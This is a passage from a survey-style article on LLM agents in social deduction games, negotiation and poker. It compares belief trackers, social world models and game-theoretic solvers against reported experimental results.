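The village won more often when only the werewolves saw the beliefs than when only the village side did, though the six-point difference could be chance. If the beliefs worked by helping players find the werewolves, they should have helped the villagers most, since the werewolves already know who their teammates are. Listing a werewolf's teammates as the top suspects may have led some werewolves to act against their own side, but Gao and colleagues did not test this.

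With beliefs, the witch poisoned fewer villagers but no more werewolves. Without beliefs, the witch used poison in 29 of 200 games and hit a member of the village side 22 times. With beliefs, the witch used it in 11 games and made 4 such mistakes. The witch poisoned 7 werewolves in both cases. The village won 37 more games with beliefs. Even if each of the 18 avoided mistakes had saved a game, they would account for only about half of that improvement.

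Gao and colleagues also tried a more forceful prompt telling the agents to follow the beliefs. In 80 pairs of games, it raised the share of actions that matched the beliefs only from 25.0% to 28.0%. Village wins fell from 41.2% to 36.2%, a difference well within the range of chance. The researchers suggest that there is little reason to insist on the top suspect because it often barely stands out from the next few. They recommend giving beliefs more weight when they are more certain. Because the prompt changed so few decisions, the test does not show what would happen if the agents had to follow the beliefs.

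### What a fairer comparison would settle

Gao and colleagues do not credit the extra wins to the content of the beliefs. The agents seldom followed the beliefs exactly, and the pattern across the two sides does not fit that explanation. The comparison may also have been unfair, because the agents that saw no beliefs still had a prompt designed around them, with the beliefs taken out. A prompt that refers to missing information might make an agent play worse.

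The researchers propose a control that uses a prompt written from the start for agents without a tracker. If the village wins about 39% of games with this prompt, the original comparison handicapped the agents without a tracker, and the tracker added little. If it wins about 20%, the comparison was fair and something about the belief section helped.

That control alone would not show whether the beliefs have to be correct, because a section full of probabilities might make the witch hesitate whatever the numbers are. Gao and colleagues propose a second control that keeps the same layout but shuffles the beliefs among the players. The village would still win as often if the gain came from the format, but the gain would disappear if it came from the information.

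### Taking the vote away from the model

Two other systems show how much it matters whether a language model has to interpret the tracker's output. Researchers tested both on Avalon, a game in which good players try to complete quests while evil players secretly sabotage them. Everyone votes on who joins each quest.

*CSP4SDG* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model only to turn a game's events and conversation into constraints. Some constraints must always hold, such as that a quest with one sabotage card included at least one evil player. Others, such as a player's claim to have a particular role, only change the odds. A solver goes through every possible assignment of roles and discards those that break a constraint that must hold. It scores the rest by how many of the players' statements they make true, then converts the scores into probabilities.

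Xu and colleagues measured the average probability that each method gave to a player's true role. Using only public information from 21 Avalon games, the solver scored 0.34 and a language model alone scored 0.14. Giving the model the solver's probabilities raised its score to only 0.19, below the 0.27 expected from guessing. The score stayed at 0.19 with four other models, including GPT-4.1, though all of them are now more than a year old.

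In Mafia, a game closely related to Werewolf, Xu and colleagues also made predictions from the viewpoint of a Mafia member, who already knows everyone's side. The solver was right every time. The language model was given the solver's correct answers but still assigned the true roles an average probability of only 0.89. The researchers attribute this to distraction by irrelevant conversation.

The solver has its own weakness, which is that it gives every direct claim the same large weight, no matter who makes it. But its results did not depend much on the exact weights, since multiplying or dividing them all by four changed its accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points.

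GRAIL, introduced in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025), goes further by taking the vote away from the language model. The paper illustrates the reasoning involved with a puzzle in which two of five players are evil. A quest by Alice and Bob fails, and so does one by Carol and Dave. Each pair must include one of the two evil players, so Eve, the fifth player, must be good. Versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters got this wrong.

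In GRAIL, a neural network trained on more than 100,000 recorded games estimates each player's side from the quests and votes. The tracker combines these estimates with the fixed number of evil players. The language model reads the chat and reports only whether suspicion of each player should be higher, lower or the same, which the tracker converts into a small adjustment that grows as the game goes on. A coded rule then approves a quest team only if every member is more likely good than evil. The agent's votes therefore always match its recorded beliefs, including any errors in them.

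In games between agents, teams of GRAIL agents won 75% of the time on average, against 71% for the full-size DeepSeek-R1, while writing less than a tenth as much text. GRAIL still won 75% with an 8-billion-parameter model and no adjustments from the chat, which suggests that most of its success came from the tracker and the coded rule. In games with human players, three GRAIL agents and one person on the good side won 10 of 15 games against two evil humans. Teams with OpenAI's o4-mini in place of GRAIL won 4 of 15. The difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

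GRAIL plays only the good side in a version of Avalon without special roles. Rahimirad and colleagues report that it often fails to explain its reasoning persuasively. A coded rule can make an agent vote according to its beliefs, but the agent still has to convince the other players.

### The model's own record

Sclar and colleagues doubted that larger models would learn to track beliefs without help. Later models did learn to, at least in simple cases. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, tested stories in which two people paint an object and a third sees only one of them do it. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 always gave the right answer about what the third person believed. But GPT-4o got only 9% right in a 2025 test that used stories selected to be difficult.

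Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied how models track characters' beliefs in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a different drink, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. The model marks each character, container and drink as first or second in the story, and stores the markers for the character and container together with the drink. When asked the question, it uses those markers to look back and find which drink they belong to, then looks back again to fetch the word itself. If the story says one character can see the other, a further lookback brings in what the observed character did.

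To test this account, Prakash and colleagues copied hidden states from another story into the original. In one example, the correct answer was "coffee" in the original story and "tea" in the other. Copying a state from the middle layers of Llama-3-70B made the model answer "beer", which was wrong for both. Beer was the first drink in the original, so the copied state must have carried a position rather than a word. Copying a state from a later layer, after the model had fetched the word, produced "tea". Each experiment used 80 examples that the model had originally answered correctly.

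Models do not seem to keep a separate store for beliefs. Steele and colleagues found that models hold the believed color and the real color in the same kind of internal slot, and that a separate mechanism selects between them when the question is asked. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found that the parts of Qwen2.5-14B that detect an outdated belief also respond to an outdated photograph and to a copied list in a Python program. An adjustment calculated from the photograph examples changed the model's answers about beliefs at least as strongly as one from belief examples.

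An external tracker keeps its estimate of what each person knows or hides between turns, and can store it with the event that changed it so that an auditor can trace the change. A language model on its own has to work out the estimate again each turn, but it can notice a tone of voice or an odd choice of words that the tracker's list of events leaves out. Developers can also train this ability directly. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports that reinforcement fine-tuning made several models better at working out hidden roles in Avalon and Werewolf.

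The tracker and the model form separate estimates, which can differ. A Werewolf agent might vote for one player because of something in the conversation while the tracker ranks another as the top suspect. Gao and colleagues' measure counts that vote as a mismatch, even if it is right and follows from the model's own belief. To tell whether a mismatched vote follows from that belief, researchers would also have to read the model's internal belief during the game.

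That reading would also be an imperfect standard, because it depends on when researchers take it. In Okcu and colleagues' maze, the average belief-action gap fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards, so its moves matched its internal belief better. But the share of cases in which a probe could identify the agent's exact position also fell, from 34.8% to 13.1%.

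## World models that predict how people will respond

An agent choosing between possible messages needs to know how a person would respond to each one, as well as what that person knows or wants now. In the used-car example, the world model only had to predict whether the buyer would accept each price, but most replies are more varied than a yes or a no.

### One round of SocialDreamer

*SocialDreamer* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2026) builds a world model for conversations from ordinary language models, with no extra training. The world model describes a situation in three parts: the shared physical surroundings, each person's own circumstances (including what they can see and have heard), and each person's mental state, such as beliefs, goals and trust in others. The researchers keep each person's information separate so that the system does not predict a reply based on something the speaker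 doesn't know.

In one illustration, Alice asks Bob to extend a deadline. If the agent acts for Alice, a language model first reads the conversation and writes several hypotheses about the current situation, each with a probability. For example, it might give a 50% chance that Bob is free to make exceptions and a 50% chance that his manager has forbidden them (these numbers are invented). The agent then drafts one or more messages it could send.

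For each hypothesis and each draft, a predictor works through the exchange in order. It predicts the immediate effect of the message, including what Bob makes of it, then Bob's reply, and then the situation after the reply. Each complete path is called a branch, and its probability is a product:

chance of branch = P(immediate effect) × P(reply, given that effect) × P(new situation, given that effect and reply)

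The system rescales these products so that they add up to 1. A language model then scores each branch by how much closer it brings Alice to her goal, including any opportunities it opens or closes. The expected value of a draft is the average of its scores, weighted by the probabilities of the hypotheses and branches.

When a test offers a fixed list of actions, the agent takes the one with the highest expected value. In open conversation, the language model can instead rewrite its drafts after receiving the predictions and scores, so the agent may send a message that the system never scored.

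After Bob answers, a language model judges how well each predicted reply matches the real one, and the system updates its hypotheses by Bayes' rule, as Xia and colleagues' tracker does. SocialDreamer makes its predictions before Bob replies, while the tracker estimates how likely a remark was after it is made, so anyone with SocialDreamer's log could check its predictions against what Bob said. SocialDreamer looks only one exchange ahead, unlike planners that search a tree of possible replies.

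### More deals, less money

Sun and colleagues tested SocialDreamer on the hard scenarios of SOTOPIA, the set of role-played conversations that Xia and colleagues also used. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ran the agent, GPT-6.1 Terra played the other person, and GPT-6.2 Sol graded the results. They used 90 of the 100 cases, leaving out five about revenge or hurting others and five about selling something the seller did not own. They compared SocialDreamer with the same language model alone and with Foresee and Act, an earlier method that predicts a single outcome before replying.

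| Measure | Model alone | Foresee and Act | SocialDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal achievement (0 to 10) | 3.44 | 3.58 | 4.49 |
| Believability (0 to 10) | 8.49 | 7.86 | 7.72 |
| Knowledge gained (0 to 10) | 5.24 | 5.40 | 5.78 |
| Relationship (−5 to 5) | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Financial and material benefit (−5 to 5) | 0.38 | 0.28 | −0.26 |

Half the cases involved bargaining. SocialDreamer closed a deal in 35 of these 45 cases, compared with 17 for Foresee and Act, but its completed deals scored slightly lower on goal achievement (3.26 vs. 3.35). It seems to have gained mainly by conceding more to avoid a breakdown, much like the accommodating car sellers in Cosentino and colleagues' study. In tasks where the two sides competed to divide something up, it did worse than the other methods.

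When the researchers removed the Bayesian update, the goal score fell to 4.21. When they also stopped predicting the other person's replies and had the system predict the next situation directly, it fell to 3.93. That is still well above the 3.44 the model scored working alone, so nearly half of the improvement did not come from either part. Some of it may come from extra computation, since the model working alone only wrote its next message. The Bayesian update also lowered the financial score from 0.06 to −0.26.

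### Other ways to record a social situation

*Social World Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Foresee and Act, a method in which an agent drafts an action, a language model predicts one possible next state, and the agent revises its draft. The record of each state describes the surroundings, what each person observes and what each person does. It lists beliefs and feelings among the observations, marked with a tag. If another person might either agree or take offense, the predicted state includes only one of these reactions and doesn't give its probability.

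Zhou and colleagues first tested the record on questions about stories and conversations. Adding it to the prompt improved results in 30 of 35 combinations of model and benchmark. It helped most on FANToM, where people join and leave a conversation and so miss parts of it. The average score there rose from 39% to 50%. A weaker model can also write useful records. On one set of stories, o1 scored 83.5% alone and 94.3% with records written by o3-mini, which did worse than o1 on that test. Of 64 wrong answers that o1 gave using its own records, the researchers traced about 80% to mistakes in the record and 8% to poor reasoning from it.

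In SOTOPIA conversations, the method raised goal scores by up to 18%, though some pairings of agent and world model scored the same or worse. Sun and colleagues tested the same method with a different agent, partner and judge, and found a gain of only 4%. The two teams' results also differed in competitive scenarios, where one of Zhou and colleagues' agents gained more than it did in cooperative ones, but SocialDreamer did badly at dividing things up.

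*Social World Model for Lifelong Social Intelligence* (Luo, 2026) divides records of conversations into five parts: setting, observation, mental state, action and dialogue. Separating action from dialogue helps to distinguish a sound strategy that is badly worded from a polite message that achieves nothing. The system turns these records into examples of better and worse choices, which Luo used to train a language model with 7 billion parameters. Despite the paper's title, the system does not forecast replies before the agent speaks.

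In the tests, the model had to coordinate several computer-run characters, for example to plan a birthday party on a limited budget. Training raised the share of episodes it passed from 37.8% to 64.4%, and the average share of subgoals it completed from 43.6% to 58.2%. Gemini 3 Flash passed 60.0% of episodes. Each model played only 45 episodes, so the trained model passed just two more than Gemini. On the hardest scenarios, the trained and untrained models both passed 33%.

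The training rewarded much the same measures that the test used. It was also fragile: the model passed 57.8% of episodes when the quality threshold for training examples was 0.7, but none when it was 0.5. Luo takes this kind of collapse as evidence that the quality of the feedback matters more than the training method. Models trained with three other methods, all without the full set of checks, passed between 0% and 48.9% of episodes.

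### How a small error changes the choice

A small error in one forecast can change the decision of an agent that compares expected values. Suppose the agent acts for a landlord whose tenant has missed a payment, and can either offer a payment plan or send a formal demand. The plan is worth 8 to the landlord if the tenant keeps to it and 2 if not, and the world model predicts a 70% chance that the tenant will keep to it. The demand is worth 9 if the tenant pays at once and 4 if the tenant moves out, and these outcomes are equally likely.

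A: 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2

B: 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.5

The agent sends the demand. If the world model had predicted an 80% chance that the tenant would keep to the plan, A would have been worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8, and the agent would have offered the plan. The choice changes at 75%, so an error of just over five percentage points is enough to change how the agent treats the tenant, even though the tenant's behavior is the same in both cases.

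Multiplying several estimates can easily produce such errors. In SocialDreamer, each branch probability is the product of three estimates. Suppose the model sets all three 5% too high for the branch where the tenant keeps to the plan, and 5% too low for the branch where the tenant does not. After rescaling, the 70% becomes about 76%, and the agent switches to the plan.

The scores matter just as much. With the same forecast, if the landlord's agent scored the tenant moving out at 3 instead of 4, B would be worth 6.0 and the agent would offer the plan. Sun and colleagues graded the conversations, not the forecasts, so their results do not show whether SocialDreamer's probabilities are accurate enough for close decisions. They name better-calibrated probabilities as a goal for future work.

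### A prediction can look right and still mislead

Suppose the world model predicts that the tenant will write "I can pay the full amount on Friday", and the tenant writes "I can pay the full amount on Friday if my wages arrive". A test that counts matching words would rate the prediction highly, even though the tenant's message calls for a different response than the predicted one.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, demonstrated the problem with simulated shopping pages. When they deleted irrelevant products from a page, it scored 0.80 out of 1 on a standard measure of word overlap. When they deleted the one product the agent needed, which made the task impossible, the page scored 0.96 because less of the text had changed.

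They propose judging a predicted state by its effect on what an agent does next. A fixed language model, called the reference agent, reads the history *h* and a state *s*. It then gives a probability to *a*, the next action in a recorded run of the task. If the action is *n* word fragments long, the formulas are:

L(s) = (1/n) × ln P(a | h, s)

R = −|L(predicted state) − L(real state)|

Dividing by *n* keeps long actions from scoring worse just because they contain more fragments. The best possible R is 0, which means the action is equally likely in both states.

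For example, suppose an action of two fragments has a total probability of 0.64 in the real state and 0.04 in the predicted one. L is ½ × ln 0.64 = −0.223 in the real state and ½ × ln 0.04 = −1.609 in the predicted one, so R is −1.386. In training, the researchers use e^R, which here is 0.25. Swapping the two probabilities gives the same result, so a prediction also scores lower if it makes the right action more probable than it is in the real state. On the shopping pages, e^R was about 0.76 after the harmless deletion and 0.10 after the harmful one.

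The measure R depends only on how likely the agent is to take the one recorded action. If the real reply makes an agent equally likely to accept or walk away, and the predicted reply makes it equally likely to accept or make a threat, R is 0 as long as the recorded action was to accept.

Huang and colleagues used this score to train world models for WebShop, a simulated online store, and TextWorld, a text adventure game. The largest improvement was in false positives, which are tasks that an agent completes in the simulation but fails in the real environment. The original simulation was too easy, which made weak agents look capable. The smallest agent, Qwen3-0.6B, solved none of 200 TextWorld tasks in the real game. It completed 85 in the original simulation, a false positive rate of 42.5%, and 19 in the retrained one, a rate of 9.5%. For the slightly larger Qwen3-1.7B, the rate fell from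 34.5% to 17.0%.

Other results were modest. When Qwen3-8B used the world model to look ahead in WebShop, its success rate rose from 14.5% to 24.0% with the original version and 25.5% with the retrained one. GPT-4o's rose from 19.0% to 26.0% and 26.5%, respectively. Most of the benefit came from looking ahead, and retraining added little. The choice of reference agent also mattered, since one alternative removed the improvement in how often Qwen3-8B's WebShop successes carried over from the simulation to the real store.

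These tests used shopping tasks and text games, not social interactions. A similar test for negotiation could compare the agent's next offer after a predicted reply with its next offer after the real one. This would measure whether the prediction misled the agent, but a prediction could pass even if it misrepresented the other person's reasons for replying that way.

### Invented facts that stay in the plan

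A wrong prediction does more damage when the agent later treats it as something that happened. Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, describe an agent that tries to open a door and assumes it succeeded. The door is still closed, but the agent plans its next steps as if it were open, and may keep doing so even after failing to enter the next room. An agent could make the same mistake with people if it predicted that Bob would agree to an extension and then planned Alice's week as if he had already agreed.

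Their remedy, Hybrid World-Model Planning, checks the language model against a small neural network trained on real examples of what each action does. The task is a network of linked items, each with a status such as pending, completed or failed. The small network predicts the result of each available action, along with its value and risk, and the language model sees the most valuable and the riskiest options. It picks an action and states which items it expects to change. The program then compares this with the network's prediction:

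agreement = items that both expect to change / items that either expects to change

If the language model predicts changes to items 1 and 2 and the network predicts changes to items 2 and 3, agreement is 1/3. Low agreement makes the language model revise its prediction or its action, and moderate agreement raises the estimated risk. But the formula compares only which items change, not what they change to, so agreement is 1 even if the language model predicts that a step will be completed and the network predicts that it will fail.

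In four planning benchmarks, the hybrid succeeded in 83.8% of tasks, compared with 66.8% for a language-model agent that could replan and 76.6% for the next-best hybrid. Song and Cai ran these tests with a simulator calibrated to the behavior of GPT-4o-mini, not with a language model. The simulator also simulated how often corrections worked, so the size of the gain depends on how well it imitated GPT-4o-mini. The approach also needs many reliable records of what follows from each action, which are easy to collect for a workflow but much harder to collect for Bob's responses.

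### When a forecast makes the agent worse

*Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without world models in two text environments, one with household tasks and one with science experiments. GPT-5.4-mini completed 49% of the household tasks without a world model, but 42% with one earlier world model and 39% with another. Across different agents and environments, adding one of these two world models lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons.

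Their own system, WorldEvolver, tries to make forecasts more reliable without retraining. It keeps a record of what followed each past action and retrieves the most similar cases when making a new prediction. When a prediction is wrong, a language model writes a general rule to avoid the mistake, and the system drops rules that later evidence contradicts. It also hides any forecast whose confidence falls below a threshold, so the agent acts without it. Confidence is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to each fragment of its prediction.

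Agents using Gemma 4 26B, a smaller model, did better with WorldEvolver than with no world model in all four settings. Agents using GPT-5.4-mini did better with it in only two, and the differences for these agents were within the margin of error in all four settings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a world model helps stronger models less because they already predict the effects of their actions well.

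More accurate predictions also did not lead to much better decisions. Clearing the memory before each new run cut the share of exactly correct predictions in the science environment from 52% to 21%. In a separate planning test, clearing it before each task lowered success by only about one percentage point. Many wrong predictions never changed what the agent did, and the agent could recover from others once it saw the real result.

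Both remedies would need changes for use with people. Two buyers can respond differently to the same offer, whereas opening the same cupboard in a text game reliably gives the same result. The confidence score can also be too low, because a refusal can be worded in many ways. A model that predicts a refusal with certainty may still give a low probability to any particular wording, and the threshold would then hide a useful forecast.

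### Training the foresight into the model

An alternative is to train the language model itself to predict outcomes before it acts. *Internalizing the Future* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this with a 2-billion-parameter model. At chosen steps, the model writes a short forecast of how its plan will unfold and a percentage chance of success, then acts.

The researchers found that teaching the format alone was not enough. When they fine-tuned an ordinary version of the model on examples with forecasts, it averaged 37.4 on search questions, slightly below the 38.2 it averaged when fine-tuned on examples without forecasts. The model had learned to write plausible forecasts that did not predict much. They call this the format-capability gap.

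They therefore added forecasts to a much larger training set at an earlier stage. Another language model, which could see how each recorded task turned out, wrote a forecast for the step before. After this training, examples with forecasts gave 41.8 and examples without gave 39.9.

In a final stage, the model practiced on tasks and received rewards for correct answers, for forecasts whose keywords matched what happened, and for realistic confidence. The confidence reward is I − (q − I)², where *q* is the stated chance of success and *I* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A model that states 90% and succeeds gets 0.99. If it fails, it gets −0.81, whereas stating 50% would have given it −0.25. The researchers also rewarded the model's actions partly according to its own stated confidence, relying on the squared penalty to discourage exaggeration.

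The finished model averaged 50.6 on search questions, against 48.7 for the best version that predicted future states but not the chance of success. On competition mathematics, it averaged 29.5% correct against 27.7%. Zhang and colleagues did not test it on conversations. The design needs no separate simulator, and the model learns to forecast at the same time as it learns to act on its forecasts.

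Using the same network to write the forecast and choose the action makes the forecast harder to examine separately. The forecast still appears as text, which the researchers describe as a transparent signal, but higher scores do not show that the action depends on what the forecast says. With SocialDreamer, an auditor could change the predicted chance that Bob refuses, rerun the later steps and see whether the message to him changes. In the trained model, an auditor could edit the written forecast, but the network may also have made predictions that it never wrote down, and the edit would not change those. Developers also cannot replace a poor predictor of people's replies without retraining the model that talks to them.

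## Game solvers that choose the move

A world model predicts how a buyer will respond to an offer, while a game solver computes both sides' strategies together. A solver can only work on a conversation that someone has first turned into a formal game.

### Firm or soft

Suppose two negotiators, A and B, each decide at the same time whether to be firm or soft. The table shows A's payoff first and B's second.

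| | B is firm | B is soft |
|---|---|---|
| A is firm | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| A is soft | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

If both are firm, the talks collapse. If both are soft, each gets 2, but this is not an equilibrium because either could get 3 by switching to firm.

The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one negotiator is firm and the other is soft. The firm one would drop from 3 to 2 by softening, and the soft one would drop from 1 to 0 by standing firm. In the third, both choose at random. If B is firm with probability *p*, A's expected payoffs are:

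firm: 0 × p + 3 × (1 − p) = 3 − 3p

soft: 1 × p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 − p

These are equal when *p* is 1/2, so A then has no reason to prefer either move. The same holds for B. A strategy that gives probabilities to several moves is called a mixed strategy. When both negotiators choose each move half the time, each gets 1.5 on average, and a quarter of the talks collapse.

An agent that follows the mixed equilibrium may be firm with one customer and soft with the next, even if the two cases are identical. Its strategy is coherent, but it fails the test of behaving the same way when a situation recurs. The strategy also gives each side 1.5, instead of the 2 each would get if both were soft.

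The definition of an equilibrium does not determine which of the three to play. In practice the developer decides, sometimes without noticing, by choosing the solver's starting point or its rule for breaking ties. If two developers each pick the equilibrium in which their own agent stands firm, both agents stand firm and get nothing.

### Regret minimization

Many solvers look for an equilibrium by playing the game against themselves over and over. After each round, the program computes how much better each alternative move would have done, and adds this to a running total called regret. For a move *a*, after *T* rounds:

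R(a) = Σ [u(a, bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ)], summed over rounds t = 1 to T

Here *aₜ* is the player's own move in round *t*, *bₜ* is the other player's move, and *u* is the payoff. Under a common rule, the program then plays each move with probability proportional to that move's regret, treating negative regrets as zero.

Suppose both negotiators start soft. Each gets 2 but would have got 3 by being firm, so firm has a regret of 1 and both switch to it. Now each gets 0 but would have got 1 by being soft, so soft also has a regret of 1. Because the regrets are equal, each side then plays firm half the time. Both moves now have the same expected payoff, so a program that works with expected payoffs stays at this mixed equilibrium.

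If A starts firm and B starts soft, neither move has positive regret. A program that keeps its current move in that case will leave A firm and B soft forever, so the starting point determines who gets 3.

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) extends this idea to games with several turns and hidden information by tracking regret separately at each decision point. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as poker, the average of the strategies it tries approaches an equilibrium. In other games, including most bargaining, average play is only guaranteed to approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain by committing in advance to a different strategy.

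### A conversation as a game

*Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp, Patel and colleagues, 2024) showed how to put a conversation into this form. The players were copies of PaLM 2, a Google language model now several generations old. Each move was an instruction from a short list, such as to use a calm, assertive or submissive tone, and the model then wrote a message that followed it.

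When a player chose an instruction, its information state consisted of the messages so far, its own earlier instructions, and private facts such as which fruit it owned and how much it valued each kind. When the conversation ended, a language model read it and gave each player a payoff. This let CFR search the tree of possible instructions and replies, and the instruction it chose went into the model's prompt for the next message.

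The researchers generated 200 games in each of three domains. They measured how much a player gained by switching to the solver's strategy when both players had been playing without guidance, and how much a player could gain by abandoning the solver's strategy when both were following it.

| Domain | What the solver chose | Gain from following the solver | Remaining incentive to deviate |
|---|---|---|---|
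| Debate | An appeal to logic, authority or emotion | 0.106 | 0.024 |
| Scheduling a meeting | The day to propose | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| Trading fruit | The tone | 0.038 | 0.009 |

In each domain, the remaining incentive to change strategy was about a quarter of the gain, so the strategies were close to an equilibrium but not at one. This result applies only to the instructions on the list. When Gemp and colleagues let a language model propose new tones for the fruit game, "angry" did better against the existing equilibrium than any of the original tones.

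The original equilibrium had favored "submissive". After three additions, it consisted mostly of "assertive", "angry" and "enthusiastic". The researchers also applied the Nash bargaining solution, a rule that selects an efficient outcome and treats the two sides symmetrically. The result was "calm", and they suggest that the players might gain more in total by staying calm. As in the game of firm and soft, the recommended behavior depends on which kind of solution the developer chooses.

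A solver can steer the conversation only as far as the messages reflect its instructions. In debate, a classifier recognized the instructed style in 75 of 100 messages from the smaller of two PaLM 2 models. With the larger model, which the researchers used for the main results, the classifier recognized the debate style 47% of the time and the tone 43% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. It recognized the day of the week 26% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Some of these errors may be the classifier's own, since it was the same language model with a different prompt.

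The solver values each instruction by the conversations that follow from it, so the measured gains do not depend on whether messages match their labels. But the labels can mislead anyone reading the log, because only 17% of messages written under the instruction "submissive" came across as submissive.

The payoffs contained errors too. On short test exchanges with known outcomes, the larger model got the sign of the payoff wrong in 2% of fruit trades and 12% of meetings. In one conversation that ended without a deal, it made up a swap of six kiwis for four blueberries, then valued the blueberries using the wrong player's preferences. The gains in the table are based on payoffs scored this way.

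### Offers from a linear program

A tone is only part of a negotiation. Kwon, Hae and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRA*, built an agent that also computes the terms of each offer. Two players divide up camping supplies, and each scores points according to how much it values what it gets. The agent first asks about its partner's priorities. GPT-4o then sets up a linear program, which finds the division that maximizes a weighted sum within a limit:

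maximize Sₐ + (1 − λ) × Sₚ, subject to Sₐ ≤ Sₘₐₓ

*Sₐ* is the agent's score, *Sₚ* is the partner's, and *Sₘₐₓ* is a cap on how much the agent asks for. The weight λ runs from 0, where the partner's points count as much as the agent's own, to 1, where they don't count. Suppose a bundle of firewood is worth 3 points to the agent and 5 to the partner. If λ is 0.9, the partner's 5 points count as 0.5, so the program keeps the firewood unless the cap prevents it. If λ is 0.3, they count as 3.5, so it gives the firewood away.

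GPT-4o sets λ and the cap at each turn, roughly following tit for tat. On average, it chose a λ of about 0.9 when the partner had just become greedier and 0.3 when the partner had become more generous. The agent solves the linear program for several nearby settings to get candidate offers. A language model playing the partner rates how acceptable each offer is, and the agent combines these ratings with a ranking by negotiation tactic. The linear program doesn't include the partner's strategy, so ASTRA is a planner but not strictly a game solver.

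In 100 simulated negotiations with another GPT-4o agent, an agent using ASTRA averaged 24.31 points when the two sides agreed, compared with 20.75 for the same agent without ASTRA. But it also walked away from 16% of negotiations, compared with 4% without ASTRA. The agent leaves if its partner makes no concession for three turns, and ASTRA's tougher offers probably caused more of these deadlocks.

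Each side received 5 points when a negotiation failed. Including those failures, the optimizer raised the agent's average only from 20.12 to 21.22 and lowered its partner's from 16.36 to 12.98, so the two sides together scored less than without it. Against a partner told to be greedy, ASTRA walked away 85% of the time and averaged 7.9 points.

Kwon and colleagues also asked six negotiation experts to rate how strategic the replies were on a four-point scale. ASTRA's replies averaged 2.91 and its partner's averaged 1.98. The experts judged how well each reply advanced the agent's own goals, so a reply could rate highly even if it led to a worse result for the pair.

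### Poker with a solver

In most conversations nobody knows the equilibrium, which makes it hard to judge how well an agent plays. Poker has solvers strong enough to serve as a standard. It also calls for mixed strategies, because an opponent can learn to predict a player who always bluffs in the same situations.

Language models seldom randomize between moves on their own. *GENSTRAT* (2026) gave models the same prompt ten times at decisions where the equilibrium strategy is to randomize. No model matched the equilibrium probabilities. The strongest models nearly always chose the move that the equilibrium plays more often, and GPT-6 Astra varied its answer at only 9% of these decisions. An ideal opponent could have gained only about 0.02 chips per deal by exploiting this habit in GPT-6 Astra.

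Models that fail to randomize their moves may still be able to do the mathematics. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) describes ten replies in which Claude Haiku 5.5 correctly calculated its equilibrium probabilities and then picked the more probable move instead of randomizing. A program with a random number generator can choose moves with exactly the calculated probabilities.

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes ToolPoker, a system in which a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, consults a poker solver. ToolPoker sends the solver one query and gets back a recommended action along with figures such as the chance of winning. The model includes these in its reasoning and then states its action. The researchers first trained the model on about 5,000 examples of expert-style reasoning with the solver calls written in, then used reinforcement learning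 to reward it for matching the solver's action, following the format and calling the tool correctly.

They tested it in two simplified forms of poker, Leduc Hold'em and Limit Texas Hold'em, over 100 games against each opponent. The table shows net chips won or lost.

| Player | Leduc, against the CFR+ solver | Leduc, average of four opponents | Limit, against the DeepCFR solver | Limit, average of four opponents |
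|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B alone | −68.5 | −73.0 | −101.0 | −121.6 |
| o4-mini alone | −8.0 | −2.6 | −117.0 | −42.2 |
| ToolPoker | −3.0 | +6.8 | −5.0 | +45.0 |

ToolPoker nearly broke even against the solvers, losing 3 to 5 chips over 100 games. Dai and colleagues attribute the losses to occasional mistakes in calling the tool, though losses this small could easily be luck.

Unaided models sometimes acted against their own reasoning. In one hand, Qwen2.5-3B wrote that its cards were weak and it should fold, then raised. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to rate how well each model's actions matched its reasoning, from 0 to 2. Qwen2.5-7B scored about 1.7 alone and close to 2 with ToolPoker. ToolPoker also made its reasoning much more accurate about facts such as hand strength, for which it had scored below 0.9 alone.

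The model's reasoning can be expected to match its action well, because the solver's recommendation appears in the text before the model chooses, and training rewards the model for choosing it. This match does not mean that the reasoning explains the solver's choice. A CFR solver picks moves from accumulated regrets, and the model then writes a justification in the style of a professional player. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) instead takes the explanation from the solver, by converting its probabilities into a decision tree that people can read.

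### Poker with rules instead

*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports expert-level play without running a solver during the game. The system plays two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em, a far larger game than ToolPoker's. A program reads the cards and the betting, classifies the situation using about 60 betting patterns and 23 types of hand, and retrieves advice that experienced players wrote for that situation.

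The program also gives each hand an attack budget and a defense budget, which shrink with each bet depending on the bet's size. A medium-strength hand might have enough budget to call one bet but not three. Once the budgets have ruled out unreasonable actions, the language model chooses among the rest.

The opponent was GTO Wizard, a leading poker program. Results are in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand, with one standard error.

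| Player | Result against GTO Wizard |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with PokerSkill | −57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with PokerSkill | −80 ± 29 |
| PokerSkill's rules with no language model | −132 ± 19 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | −132 ± 25 |
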